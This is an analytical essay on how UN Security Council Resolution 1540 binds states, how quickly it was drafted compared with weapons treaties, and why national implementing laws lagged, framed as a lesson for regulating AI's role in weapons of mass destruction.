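# How Fast Does a Security Council Mandate Take Effect? Resolution 1540, National Laws and the Pace of AI

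## How a Council resolution binds states, and what Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council is the fifteen-member UN body with the main responsibility for international peace and security. On 28 April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which orders every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private persons and groups, and to pass national laws to do so. The resolution became binding without approval from any parliament, so people who want all states to prevent the use of artificial intelligence in making such weapons often look to the Council. A treaty would bind only the states that chose to join it. But much of Resolution 1540 requires states to legislate, and eighteen years later many had done so only partly. AI capabilities change within months, so the value of a fast Council decision depends on which of its requirements take effect on the day of the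 vote.

### Where the power to bind comes from

The Council's authority comes from a treaty, the 1945 Charter of the United Nations. Five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members to two-year terms. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. Under Article 25, all UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council".

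That sentence is why states do not ratify Council resolutions. The original members ratified the Charter, and states that joined later had to accept its obligations as a condition of entry. Both groups consented once, in advance, to decisions they could not yet know.

A dispute about Namibia tested how far this consent reaches. The Council had declared South Africa's continued rule there illegal and called on other states to avoid dealings that implied it was legal. The International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's main court, advised that such decisions bind every UN member, including Council members that voted against them and states with no seat on the Council. Article 25 does not bind states outside the UN. That exception was small in 2004, when the UN had 191 members, although the wording of Resolution 1540 covers "all States".

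The Council acts against threats to the peace under Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it determines that a threat exists and then recommends or decides on a response. Article 41 covers responses short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport links or diplomatic relations. Under Article 103, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its conflicting obligations under any other international agreement, so a state cannot cite an older trade treaty to avoid complying with a Council decision. Resolution 1540 opens with the determination Article 39 requires, that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", and then invokes Chapter VII by name.

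An order to write criminal laws is not much like the examples in Article 41. Until 2001 the Council had used Chapter VII for particular conflicts and countries. Resolution 1373, adopted that year after the September 11 attacks, was the first legislative resolution, meaning a binding one that sets general rules for all states and is not tied to one conflict or country. Resolution 1540 was the second. Some international lawyers think the Council may act under Chapter VII only on a specific situation. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argues that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not the text of Article 39, and that the list in Article 41 was never meant to be complete.

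Ahlström also records a more difficult objection, that on the general regulation of armaments the Charter lets the Council only draw up plans to put to the members. This objection seems weaker against a resolution aimed mainly at private access to weapons than it would be against one that set the size of national arsenals. In practice, states would for now have to treat Resolution 1540 as valid unless a court agreed to review it and found otherwise, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) point out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

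### The treaty route, and the step both routes share

A treaty takes longer to bind states. They first negotiate a text and adopt it, at a conference normally by a two-thirds vote. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for making treaties, that vote only fixes the wording. Adopting a treaty therefore creates no duties yet, whereas a binding Council resolution creates them when the Council adopts it. Governments then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, signing does not commit a state to its terms, though the state must refrain in the meantime from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

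Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. A treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, which often happens only after a set number of states have ratified. A state that ratifies afterwards is bound from a later date, and one that never ratifies has no obligations under the treaty. A conference adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

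The three main treaties on these weapons were faster than that, but none was quick. The table gives Ahlström's dates alongside Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's membership figures for 2004.

| Instrument | Opened for signature, or adopted by the Council | Began to bind | States bound in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | about 189 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 151 |
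| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 164 |
| Resolution 1540 | 28 April 2004 | 28 April 2004 | all 191 UN members |

The gaps run from twenty months to more than four years, not counting the negotiations before signature. They also leave out states that had never joined, such as India, Israel and Pakistan in the case of the nuclear treaty.

Both a treaty and a Council resolution then need an implementing law, the national statute or regulation that turns an international duty into rules for people and companies. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory, and Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires criminal legislation in some detail. Under the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform, but it still has to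 draft the statute and get it passed.

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that ratification gives a state time to seek approval at home and enact the necessary legislation. A careful government can therefore pass its law before the treaty binds it. A Council resolution imposes the obligation first, and in 2004 some governments complained that their legislatures would have an international duty to pass certain laws before they had any part in accepting that duty.

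Adoption time runs from the first proposal of an international rule to the day it legally binds states. For Resolution 1540, this took about seven months, counted from an American proposal in September 2003. Implementation time runs from that day until a state has the required laws in force and applies them, so it varies by state. The United Kingdom already had most of the statutes in 2004, which made its implementation time close to zero on paper. The period is still running for any state that has yet to pass any of the required laws.

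A fair comparison of treaties and Council resolutions has to add adoption time and implementation time together for each state. A government that legislates before it ratifies a treaty will show almost no implementation time, because it drafted its laws during the adoption time.

### The text of Resolution 1540

The numbered paragraphs of the resolution differ in legal weight. Ahlström reads those in which the Council "decides" as binding and the rest as recommendations. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, finds the legally binding duties on states in paragraphs 1 to 3, which share the words "all States shall". The verb is a good but inconclusive guide. In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice held that a paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" was binding, and it advised weighing the wording, the debates, the Charter articles invoked and the circumstances.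 Resolution 1540, however, uses both "decides" and "calls upon", so the Council very probably meant different things by them.

Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström takes "any form of support" to include money, goods and technology as well as finished weapons. A government can comply on the first day by withholding support, so this paragraph took practical effect at once.

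A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition does not depend on motive, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that it is wide enough to cover an ordinary company that moves chemical weapons without government authorisation. Ahlström gives the private supply network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan as an example of a non-state actor, but Datan doubts that the definition would have covered it, because the network's ties to the Pakistani state were deliberately blurred. The disagreement is about the facts of who had authorised what, and a definition based on "lawful authority" will leave such cases unresolved.

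Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing the things on that list. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. Ahlström observes that in most countries the word "laws" means the legislature must be involved, and the paragraph lets each state follow its own national procedures. The Council set no deadline for the laws, did not define "appropriate" or "effective", and published no drafting record that might clarify either word. Each state therefore largely judges for itself whether its laws are good enough.

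Paragraph 3 requires controls that take far more administration than a criminal prohibition. Under 3(a), states must account for weapons-related items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. Under 3(b), they must protect the items physically. Paragraph 3(c) requires border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering. Paragraph 3(d) requires controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the financing and transport services that support this trade, and on end users, with penalties for violating the export rules. These duties apply to everyone who handles the items, including state bodies and licensed industry.

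Resolution 1540 also covers "related materials", which its footnote defines as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery, provided that they are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national control lists. Many of these items are dual-use, with ordinary civilian purposes. Ahlström objects that the Council never named the treaties or arrangements, or specified whose national list counts. During the debate on the resolution, Pakistan argued that lists from closed export-control groups could not automatically apply to states outside them. One such group, the Australia Group, controls equipment relevant to chemical and biological weapons and had just over thirty members. Two states can therefore both claim to control "related materials" but mean quite different sets of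 goods.

Paragraphs 1, 2 and 3 all bound states from 28 April 2004. The effect of paragraphs 2 and 3 on anyone other than governments came later, because a state must first create any ban on private persons, licensing scheme or power to stop cargo at the border. Some of these measures need trained staff and equipment as well as a statute.

In paragraph 4, the Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all Council members, for an initial period of no more than two years. The Committee was to report to the Council on how states carried out the resolution. For this purpose, the Council called upon states to send a first report within six months, by 28 October 2004, on steps they "have taken or intend to take", so a state with no law could report a plan instead.

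Paragraph 5 prevents the resolution from altering rights and duties under the three weapons treaties, so the Council gave up any priority over them that Article 103 might have given the resolution. In paragraph 11, the Council said it would monitor implementation closely and might make further decisions. It set no sanctions for states that fail to comply and did not authorise the use of force against them. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that if a state will not cooperate, the Committee can only report this to the Council.

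### One laboratory in two states

Suppose a private company rents a laboratory and starts making a toxin for use as a weapon, without asking any government for permission. The company is a non-state actor under Resolution 1540 because it is not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

In a state with implementing laws, the company is committing a crime. The United Kingdom in 2004 is a fair example, since its statutes included the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Police can search the premises, and prosecutors can charge the people who made the toxin. If the legislation follows paragraph 2 closely, they can also charge anyone who paid for the work or knowingly helped. The purpose of the work may be hard to prove, since toxins also have peaceful uses. The paragraph 3 controls can help, because if the state lists the toxin and punishes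 unlicensed possession, prosecutors can charge the company for having no licence without proving its purpose.

If the same laboratory were in a state that had passed none of these laws, the resolution would bind that state just as it binds the first. Its government must not support the company and must pass the required law. But paragraph 2 is addressed to states, so it contains no offence with which a prosecutor could charge the company and no penalty for a court to impose. The state also has no licensing requirement for the company to breach. The police might find a breach of some public health or waste rule, or they might have to wait until somebody gets hurt. The 1540 Committee can note the missing law in its matrix, the table it keeps on each state's measures, and other governments can press for one, but neither gives the police grounds to shut the laboratory. Ahlström reports that in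 2006 the Committee expressed concern about states whose territory could serve as a "safe haven" in this way.

Membership of the Biological Weapons Convention would not help the second state's prosecutor. Like Resolution 1540, the convention obliges the state to prohibit such work but leaves it to define the offence in its own law.

The Committee found intermediate cases in the first national reports. Several states cited their export-control laws as proof that they had carried out paragraph 2. Such a law would apply to the company when it shipped the toxin abroad, but not while it made and stored it at home. Other states had new anti-terrorism statutes that made it a crime for terrorist organisations to acquire these weapons. Those statutes may not cover the company if it works for money and has no link to a terrorist organisation, although the resolution requires the state to prohibit the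 company's conduct.

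## The case that a Council resolution is the fastest route to a universal duty

In the laboratory example, the state with no implementing law still has a duty to pass one. Supporters of the Council route argue that a treaty might have taken a decade to create that duty and might never have bound that state. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst write that resolutions of this kind create law "very much more quickly than the usually slow processes of treaty-making".

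### Why supporters went to the Council

The Charter partly supports this argument. Under Article 24, as Ahlström sets out, UN members gave the Council primary responsibility for peace and security in order to ensure "prompt and effective action". A private network that trades in weapons materials has no single home country and no end date. If the Council could act only on a named conflict, it would have to wait until the network caused a crisis somewhere, which would be too late for prompt action. The drawback is that most governments have no vote, as was the case for 176 of the 191 UN members when the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. Supporters accept this when a threat is urgent and existing law does not cover it.

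Speakers repeatedly raised both conditions on 22 April 2004, when the Council debated the draft in public six days before the vote. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Spain's delegate thought it essential to "act urgently to fill a legal vacuum", because the weapons treaties did too little to keep these weapons from private groups. Algeria's delegate argued that in "the absence of binding international standards" the Council had to frame the response itself. The British delegate said that "only the Security Council can act with the necessary speed and authority", and the American delegate called the draft "the fastest means" of addressing the threat. Singapore's delegate, whose country was not on the Council, would have preferred a treaty but warned that negotiations "could take years, and time is not on our side".

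Pakistan's delegate denied that there was much of a vacuum and said the existing treaties already prescribed most of the necessary legislation. This was largely fair for states that had joined the chemical and biological conventions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable article on national laws, and Ahlström notes that its negotiators were mainly trying to stop nuclear weapons spreading from state to state. "Vacuum" was too strong a word, but the treaties left gaps on private access to nuclear weapons and in every state that had not joined them.

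The better argument for the Council is that treaty talks can fail altogether. The British delegate said the resolution should not be "held hostage" to doubts about how long a treaty would take or whether states would agree on one at all. Pakistan's delegate, though arguing the other side, cited one such failure, a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that states had negotiated for eight years only to see it "summarily rejected". Datan adds that talks on a nuclear terrorism treaty had stalled before September 2001, and that efforts to start work on fissile materials, the ingredients of a nuclear bomb, had been stuck for years. Any average of treaty adoption times leaves out such failures, because a treaty that never binds anyone has no adoption time.

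Few of the supporters wanted the Council to replace treaty-making. Algeria's delegate said that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate for the world, called the resolution exceptional, and asked for treaty negotiations to begin alongside it. New Zealand's delegate called the draft "a critical stopgap measure rather than an optimal solution". These governments endorsed a general duty now and a treaty later, a position that is easier to defend than a general preference for Council legislation.

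### Seven months of drafting

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He wanted all members to criminalise the spread of these weapons, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their territory, which is close to what paragraphs 2 and 3 now require. Datan reports that the British government had already circulated an informal paper within the European Union early in 2003, suggesting a Counter-Proliferation Committee that would draw on experience with the committee for Resolution 1373. Counting from that paper, adoption would have taken more than a year.

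The United States and Britain worked on the first versions together before bringing in China, France and Russia. Russia had an informal draft of its own. A first draft circulated among the five permanent members in October 2003, and new ones followed as often as every three or four days. Datan compared the surviving versions and found that between 16 and 19 December, the drafters put the words "Acting under Chapter VII" in front of two paragraphs, on national prohibitions and on domestic controls. In the same three days, they added a duty to enforce the controls as well as establish them, and extended the controls to equipment and technology. By January 2004, the reference to Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph.

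Shipping was harder to agree on. The drafts from December to February called on states to prevent weapons shipments "and if necessary interdict" them. This resembled the aim of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States had launched in May 2003 to intercept suspect cargoes. China wanted the wording removed. In a draft of 24 March 2004, the negotiators replaced it with a call for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", and China then accepted the text, the last of the five permanent members to do so.

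Until March, only the permanent members formally took part in the negotiations, but early drafts had already circulated well beyond them. Datan thinks this wider circulation was deliberate, because the subject was too sensitive to settle without outside comment. The sponsors then took the draft to the ten elected members. On 6 April the sponsors also met the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, as Malaysia's delegate recalled in the afternoon session of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting*. Brazil, an elected member, circulated an alternative approach on 8 April and amendments on 20 April. Its delegate complained that the sponsors had taken up only a few of the proposals.

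Six governments (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) had asked for the open debate on 22 April. The Council normally discusses its drafts behind closed doors. More than 30 states from outside the Council took part, and the US State Department's *U.S. Urges Adoption of Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) gives the total as more than 50 speakers. The chair asked each speaker to keep to four minutes.

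Outside pressure changed the text only slightly. The early drafts did not mention disarmament. The sponsors added one reference before the debate and another afterwards, the second of which encourages states to carry out the disarmament treaties they have joined. Datan suspects that the Americans and the British had held this wording back to use as a concession, which is plausible, since such references are standard in texts of this type. The sponsors also lengthened the initial life of the 1540 Committee from six months to two years. Brazil and Algeria wanted to limit Chapter VII to the first three paragraphs, but the sponsors kept it for the whole resolution. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, who are broadly sympathetic to the resolution, concede that the open meeting led to very few amendments.

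All fifteen members voted in favour on 28 April, including Pakistan, whose delegate had raised the longest list of objections six days earlier. According to the UN Security Council's record of the vote, Pakistan shared the "central objective" and acknowledged the sponsors' "serious efforts", but still complained of "restricted consultations" among the permanent members.

The Council voted 218 days after Bush's speech, a little over seven months. A Council mandate is instant only in its binding effect. The drafting was quick partly because so few governments had to agree. Pakistan's delegate said the permanent members spent five months on their part of the negotiations. The elected members then had two months at most, and most other governments had no public chance to comment until the last week. Egypt's delegate said he was surprised that the sponsors wanted a vote before the end of the month.

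### How long treaties have taken

The table compares Resolution 1540 with five treaty instruments on the same weapons. The last column gives the total adoption time, including negotiations before signature. Most of the starting points are known only to the year, so the totals are approximate.

| Instrument | First proposal or start of talks | Adopted or opened for signature | Began to bind | Adoption time |
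|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 (British proposal) | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | about 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 (working group in Geneva) | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | about 17 years |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | 1998 (Russian proposal) | 14 September 2005 | 7 July 2007 | about 9 years |
| Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 1999 (expert talks) | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | about 16 years |
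| Maritime protocols on unlawful acts at sea | 2002 (talks in the International Maritime Organization) | 14 October 2005 | 28 July 2010 | about 8 years |
| Resolution 1540 | 23 September 2003 (Bush's speech) | 28 April 2004 | 28 April 2004 | 7 months |

On these figures, the Council was at least ten times faster than any of the treaties. Treaties also gain members slowly after they enter into force. The Biological Weapons Convention had 151 parties in 2004, 29 years after it took effect. It now has 189, and four more states have signed but not ratified it, according to the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2026), the UN office that serves the treaty.

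The Chemical Weapons Convention is a poor comparison for Resolution 1540, because its negotiators had a much larger job. They wrote a complete ban, including on states' own arsenals, and a system for checking compliance. New Zealand's delegate pointed out in the 2004 debate that a verification framework is very hard to set up through a Council resolution. Some of the gap between the Convention's seventeen years and the resolution's seven months therefore comes from this difference in scope rather than the choice of route.

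The Nuclear Terrorism Convention is a much closer match. Like paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, it obliges states to make certain private conduct a crime, and it creates no inspectorate. Russia proposed the original text in 1998, according to the reference site Atomic Archive's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's entry on the convention shows that it was adopted on 13 April 2005, opened for signature that September and entered into force in July 2007. The process took nine years even though nobody defended the conduct the treaty would ban. Two decades after its adoption, roughly a third of UN members had still not joined. A count by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, shows 124 parties and 28 states that had signed without ratifying.

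The maritime protocols allow a rough comparison of speed between a treaty and a Council resolution. After the September 11 attacks, states in the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, began negotiating rules to criminalize the transport of weapons of mass destruction by sea and to allow the boarding of suspect ships. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst wrote in September 2004 that these talks were still under way, and they expected the results to overlap heavily with Resolution 1540. The Council had started later but finished first. However, it had dropped the interception of ships to win China's agreement. The protocols are stronger on this point because they provide for boarding with the consent of the state whose flag the ship flies.

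Resolution 1540 also left each state to draw up its own list of controlled goods. France's delegate explained in the debate that the Council would set the goals and leave each state free to choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. This made the text easier to agree on, and negotiators did not have to settle which materials states should control, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does in its annexes. South Africa's delegate warned that without such lists states would interpret the duty differently and produce "a multitude of control lists". After the 2004 vote, each government had to do alone some of the work that treaty negotiators do together before adoption.

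Even if half of the nine years spent on the Nuclear Terrorism Convention had gone to details that a Council resolution would have left out, the Council would still have been more than seven times as fast.

### What universal coverage adds

Speed mattered more in 2004 because only the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound almost every state. Nearly thirty states had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Resolution 1540 imposed a new duty on the most states in biological weapons, where about forty had no treaty duty to prohibit private production.

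For nuclear weapons, the resolution reached few additional states, but they were the ones that mattered most: the three holdouts, India, Israel and Pakistan, and North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal. Pakistan was also the home of the Khan network, which had come to light in 2003. A treaty amendment would have needed Pakistan's consent to bind it, whereas the Council resolution did not. New Zealand's delegate called this reach over states that had "deliberately chosen to stand outside" the treaties one of the resolution's main attractions.

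Those states had to accept much narrower duties than the ones in the treaties they had refused. The American delegate assured the meeting that the resolution would not force any state to adopt a treaty it had not joined. India's delegate went further and said that India would not accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they were contrary to its constitution or national interests. Resolution 1540 obliges India to keep nuclear weapons from private groups but leaves it as free as before to have them itself. If the sponsors had tried to use the Council to impose the Non-Proliferation Treaty on its three holdouts, Pakistan would surely not have voted in favor, and many of the governments that supported the narrower text would probably have objected too.

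Covering every state also closes a loophole. A broker who wants to arrange the sale of equipment for making toxins may look for the country with the weakest rules. Before 2004 the broker could choose one that had no international duty to legislate, because it had never joined the relevant treaty. Since 28 April 2004 every UN member has had that duty. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst write that the resolution will remove the possibility of safe havens "if effective". That condition matters because the second state in the laboratory example is still a safe haven in practice, even though the vote ended safe havens in law.

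The common duty also changes what governments can demand of each other. After the vote, a state worried about a neighbour outside the Biological Weapons Convention could point to an obligation under the Charter, where before it could only ask the neighbour to pass a law as a favour. The 1540 Committee could put the same questions to every state without first working out which treaties each had ratified. The British delegate argued that a Chapter VII resolution would give governments "the increased authority they need to introduce robust domestic measures", presumably because a minister facing a reluctant parliament could say that the law was compulsory. That may help in some countries and irritate legislators in others. Brazil's delegate wanted wording in paragraph 2 that respected the independence of national congresses.

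The sponsors knew that this pressure alone would do little for a state with no technical capacity, so the text invites states that can help to assist those that lack the laws, experience or money. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected that even willing developing countries would find the duties hard to carry out. They defended the Council's speed but did not think a quick vote would be enough, because the eventual test of its legislative resolutions would be whether states "continue to accept them as binding and implement them as required".

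### Whether 2004 was an exception

The unanimous vote may owe a lot to its timing. The Khan network had just been exposed, and Al-Qaida was known to be seeking weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004), issued on the day of the open debate, addressed Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. The permanent members might not agree as quickly on a subject when the news about it is less alarming.

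Supporters can also point to Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) describes the resolution's duties as "immediately binding on all States". States could not have convened a treaty conference in that time. The Council can act this quickly when its members agree on the need and do not stop to consult.

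Resolution 1540 is in some ways the more impressive of the two, because it did not directly follow a disaster. The Council adopted it two years and seven months after the September 11 attacks, and no terrorist group had used a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon on anything like that scale. The permanent members had also split over the invasion of Iraq little more than a year earlier, and Datan notes that the dispute over what earlier resolutions had authorised there still fed suspicion of the new text. The members still agreed to it, which shows that the Council can legislate without a fresh catastrophe and even when its permanent members are on bad terms.

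Two cases are very few, and they are not independent. Both came in the years after the attacks of September 2001, and Spain's delegate described Resolution 1540 as a continuation of Resolution 1373. Before the attacks, the Council was much slower to act. On 31 January 1992 its members, meeting at the level of heads of state and government, declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Neither event led the Council to adopt a general rule on private access to such weapons. According to Ahlström, the subject was not on the international agenda before September 2001. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 more than twelve years after the 1992 declaration.

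Measuring adoption time from the formal proposal leaves out the years before anyone with enough influence makes one. This makes treaties look faster too. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention, for example, is timed from Russia's 1998 proposal, although the danger was older. The effect is greater for the Council, because a permanent member will rarely propose a far-reaching text until it has some hope that the other four will not veto it. The seven months of 2003 and 2004 are good evidence of how long the Council needs once a permanent member is determined to have a resolution and the other four are willing to bargain over its terms, but they are little help in estimating how long the world would wait for those conditions on another subject, including AI.

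## Why critics discount early adoption, and why practitioners still value it

Critics can accept every date in the comparison with treaties and still think it measures the wrong thing. A duty to legislate doesn't stop anyone from making a toxin until a legislature acts. On this view, the vote of 28 April 2004 only began a wait for national laws, for which the Council set no deadline. The officials and researchers who help states carry out Resolution 1540 mostly agree with the critics about the wait, but they think it had to begin at some point and that starting in 2004 was much better than starting in 2012.

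### A deadline for reports and none for laws

Critics base their case on the wording of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which in paragraph 2 obliges states to adopt their laws "in accordance with their national procedures". The phrase gives a government no excuse to bypass its parliament, but it also permits every delay those procedures allow, including delays caused by committee stages, elections or a crowded calendar. A government that introduces its bill in the fourth year is following its national procedures as faithfully as one that does so in the first month.

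The resolution also requires the laws to be "appropriate effective". In the open debate of 22 April, Switzerland's delegate criticized these adjectives as too imprecise. Malaysia's delegate, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, said that vague definitions "could result in time-consuming and painstaking interpretation at the national level", according to the UN Security Council's record of the afternoon session. Before drafting a bill, officials have to work out what the duty covers, and their ministries may disagree about it. The delegate's prediction held up fairly well. *Implementing Resolution 1540* (Olberg, 2006), a study of the first national reports, cites a member of the 1540 Committee's staff who warned against underestimating how poorly states understood the resolution.

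The Council was willing to set a pace in Resolution 1373, which required states to freeze terrorist funds "without delay", as Musmeci (2023) notes in *Taking Stock*, a study of the Council's legislative resolutions. The nearest equivalent for national measures in Resolution 1540 is paragraph 6, which only "calls upon" states, "when necessary", to develop lists of controlled goods "at the earliest opportunity". The preamble mentions an "urgent need" for additional measures but imposes no duties. The only firm deadline is six months, for states' first reports.

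Resolution 1540 set no date for states to pass the required laws. The better reading is probably that they were due "within a reasonable time", though the Council never said how long that was. A lawyer might argue instead that a duty with no date falls due at once, which would put any state without the laws in breach from the first day. The sponsors did not read it that way. The British delegate said before the vote that states need not finish legislating before they first reported, and the American delegate said much the same, according to the UN Security Council's record of the morning session.

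Resolution 1540 also set no penalty for delay. The British delegate assured the meeting that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. A minister choosing between a weapons bill and a budget bill could expect little more than reminders if the weapons bill had to wait.

States' record on the reporting deadline gives little reason to expect that they would have met a deadline for passing laws. Olberg found that 51 states reported on time, although he thought the response over the following months was high by UN standards. Eight states had still not sent a first report more than 21 years after the resolution was adopted, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). States that miss a deadline for describing their plans would surely also miss one for passing statutes. Even so, a deadline for laws would have allowed the Committee to identify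 which states were late, rather than only which have gaps.

Pakistan's explanation of its vote is useful to the critics because Pakistan had just voted for the resolution. In the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's delegate said the sponsors had given an assurance that the resolution "does not seek to prescribe specific legislation", and that paragraph 2 made this explicit. Governments much friendlier to the text agreed, and Spain's delegate called it "not intrusive" for that reason. So in seven months the Council had finished an instruction for governments to write rules.

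Pakistan's point applies only to the content of the laws. States could choose that content, but they still had to pass laws. The same delegate listed the legally binding paragraphs and promised Pakistan's report within the six months.

New Zealand's delegate warned that if the Council was going to plug the gap, it had to plug it tightly, because anything less would give "a false sense that the problem has been solved". Early adoption could then do harm by taking the pressure off governments to negotiate something better. This worry looks exaggerated in hindsight, since states adopted the Nuclear Terrorism Convention within a year of the vote. However, that treaty was already well under way, so its adoption is weak evidence of whether governments would have started a new one.

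### Whether exclusion from the drafting slows the laws

Critics also argue that states that had no part in writing a rule will feel less bound to act on it, so slow national implementation may offset some of the time the Council saved by adopting it quickly. India's delegate came close to arguing this in the open debate, saying that Resolution 1373 had also passed unanimously and that its "limitations" in practice were a reason for caution about using the Council "to short-circuit the process of creating an international consensus". India also complained that reporting under the earlier counter-terrorism resolutions had produced burdensome bureaucracy without matching practical results. Mexico's delegate said that resolute commitments from states required wide participation. Chile's delegate, who had voted for the text, said afterwards that its results would depend on "general acceptance".

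India repeated its reservations in writing the day before the vote. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, refused to accept outside norms that conflicted with India's constitution or interests, but told the Council that India generally supported the draft. A government that takes this position reserves the right to legislate on its own terms, and working those out may well take longer than copying a model law.

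The academic debate on Council lawmaking is mostly about authority and only indirectly about speed. Musmeci cites Matthew Happold's description of the Council's role as "essentially reactive", which would leave little room for general rules. He also cites Stefan Talmon, in whose view such resolutions let the Council take a "pre-emptive approach" to its responsibilities. José Alvarez's 2003 essay *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* criticises Council lawmaking as a means for the most powerful state to turn its preferences into general rules. These arguments bear on delay only if parliaments that doubt the Council's authority, or resent whoever was behind the text, give the implementing bill lower priority. That is plausible, but legal arguments about the Charter cannot establish how parliaments behave.

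The available cases support both views, sometimes within one country. Indonesia had no seat on the Council in 2004, and its delegate told the open debate that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Olberg found that Indonesia's first report ran to five pages and listed only measures that predated the resolution, as the critics would expect. Yet Olberg also records that after April 2004 Indonesia sped up its work on a plan for carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

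Pakistan complained about how the permanent members had drafted the text, then acted on it anyway. Its Permanent Mission to the UN describes several specific measures the country took between 2005 and 2008 as part of a continuing review of how it was carrying out the resolution. In another statement, the Mission describes an export control division, an oversight board and national control lists, all "at par" with the standards of the export-control groups that had left Pakistan out. Both statements are the government's own account of its actions. Pakistan is also an unusual test case, because it had a vote on the resolution and the exposure of the Khan network gave it other reasons to tighten its controls. Still, a state can dislike how the Council made a rule and comply with it.

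A fair test would compare how long similar states took to legislate, according to how much say they had in the drafting. Comparing all Council members with all other states would not be a fair test, because the members in 2004 included Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, which had plenty of legal staff and already had many of the laws. It would be more informative to compare Angola and Benin, which also had votes, with neighbours that did not.

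None of the three closest studies isolates the effect of exclusion, so the claim should count as a reasonable hypothesis. Olberg counted the measures that 48 states reported, paragraph by paragraph. Musmeci studied what governments said in the Council and did not examine national statutes. In *Dionysian Disarmament*, a legal study of the Council's coercive measures on these weapons, Fry (2008) warns that the study's method cannot settle whether Council obligations cause results on the ground.

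Governments may also have grown used to Council legislation. Musmeci finds that member states widely welcomed and sponsored later legislative resolutions on foreign terrorist fighters, whereas in 2004 they supported the aim of Resolution 1540 but not always its means. By contrast, Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade because of its experience with Resolution 1540. These findings could both be true if the Council legislates less often and mainly on subjects where it expects support. In that case, resentment may explain less of the delay under future resolutions than it did under Resolution 1540.

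Wide participation does not produce laws by itself either. India had led two General Assembly resolutions on keeping these weapons from terrorists, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus before Resolution 1540. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN later said that the Assembly's representative character "validates and reinforces the commitments we assume". But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they gave no state a legal duty to pass a statute, even though every state had a say in them.

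### Why practitioners count from the vote

People who work on the resolution tend to treat adoption as the start of a process that many governments would not have begun unprompted. A foreign ministry that has to report to the 1540 Committee must first ask the ministries of trade, finance and health what they already control. The Stimson Center's case study *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* counts this contact between ministries as an important side benefit of reporting. Britain drafted a model report and sent it to several countries, some of which used it for their own reports. The Committee then compared each report with its matrix, told the government where the gaps were and asked for more information. Olberg argued that after this exchange a government could no longer claim it had not understood what to report.

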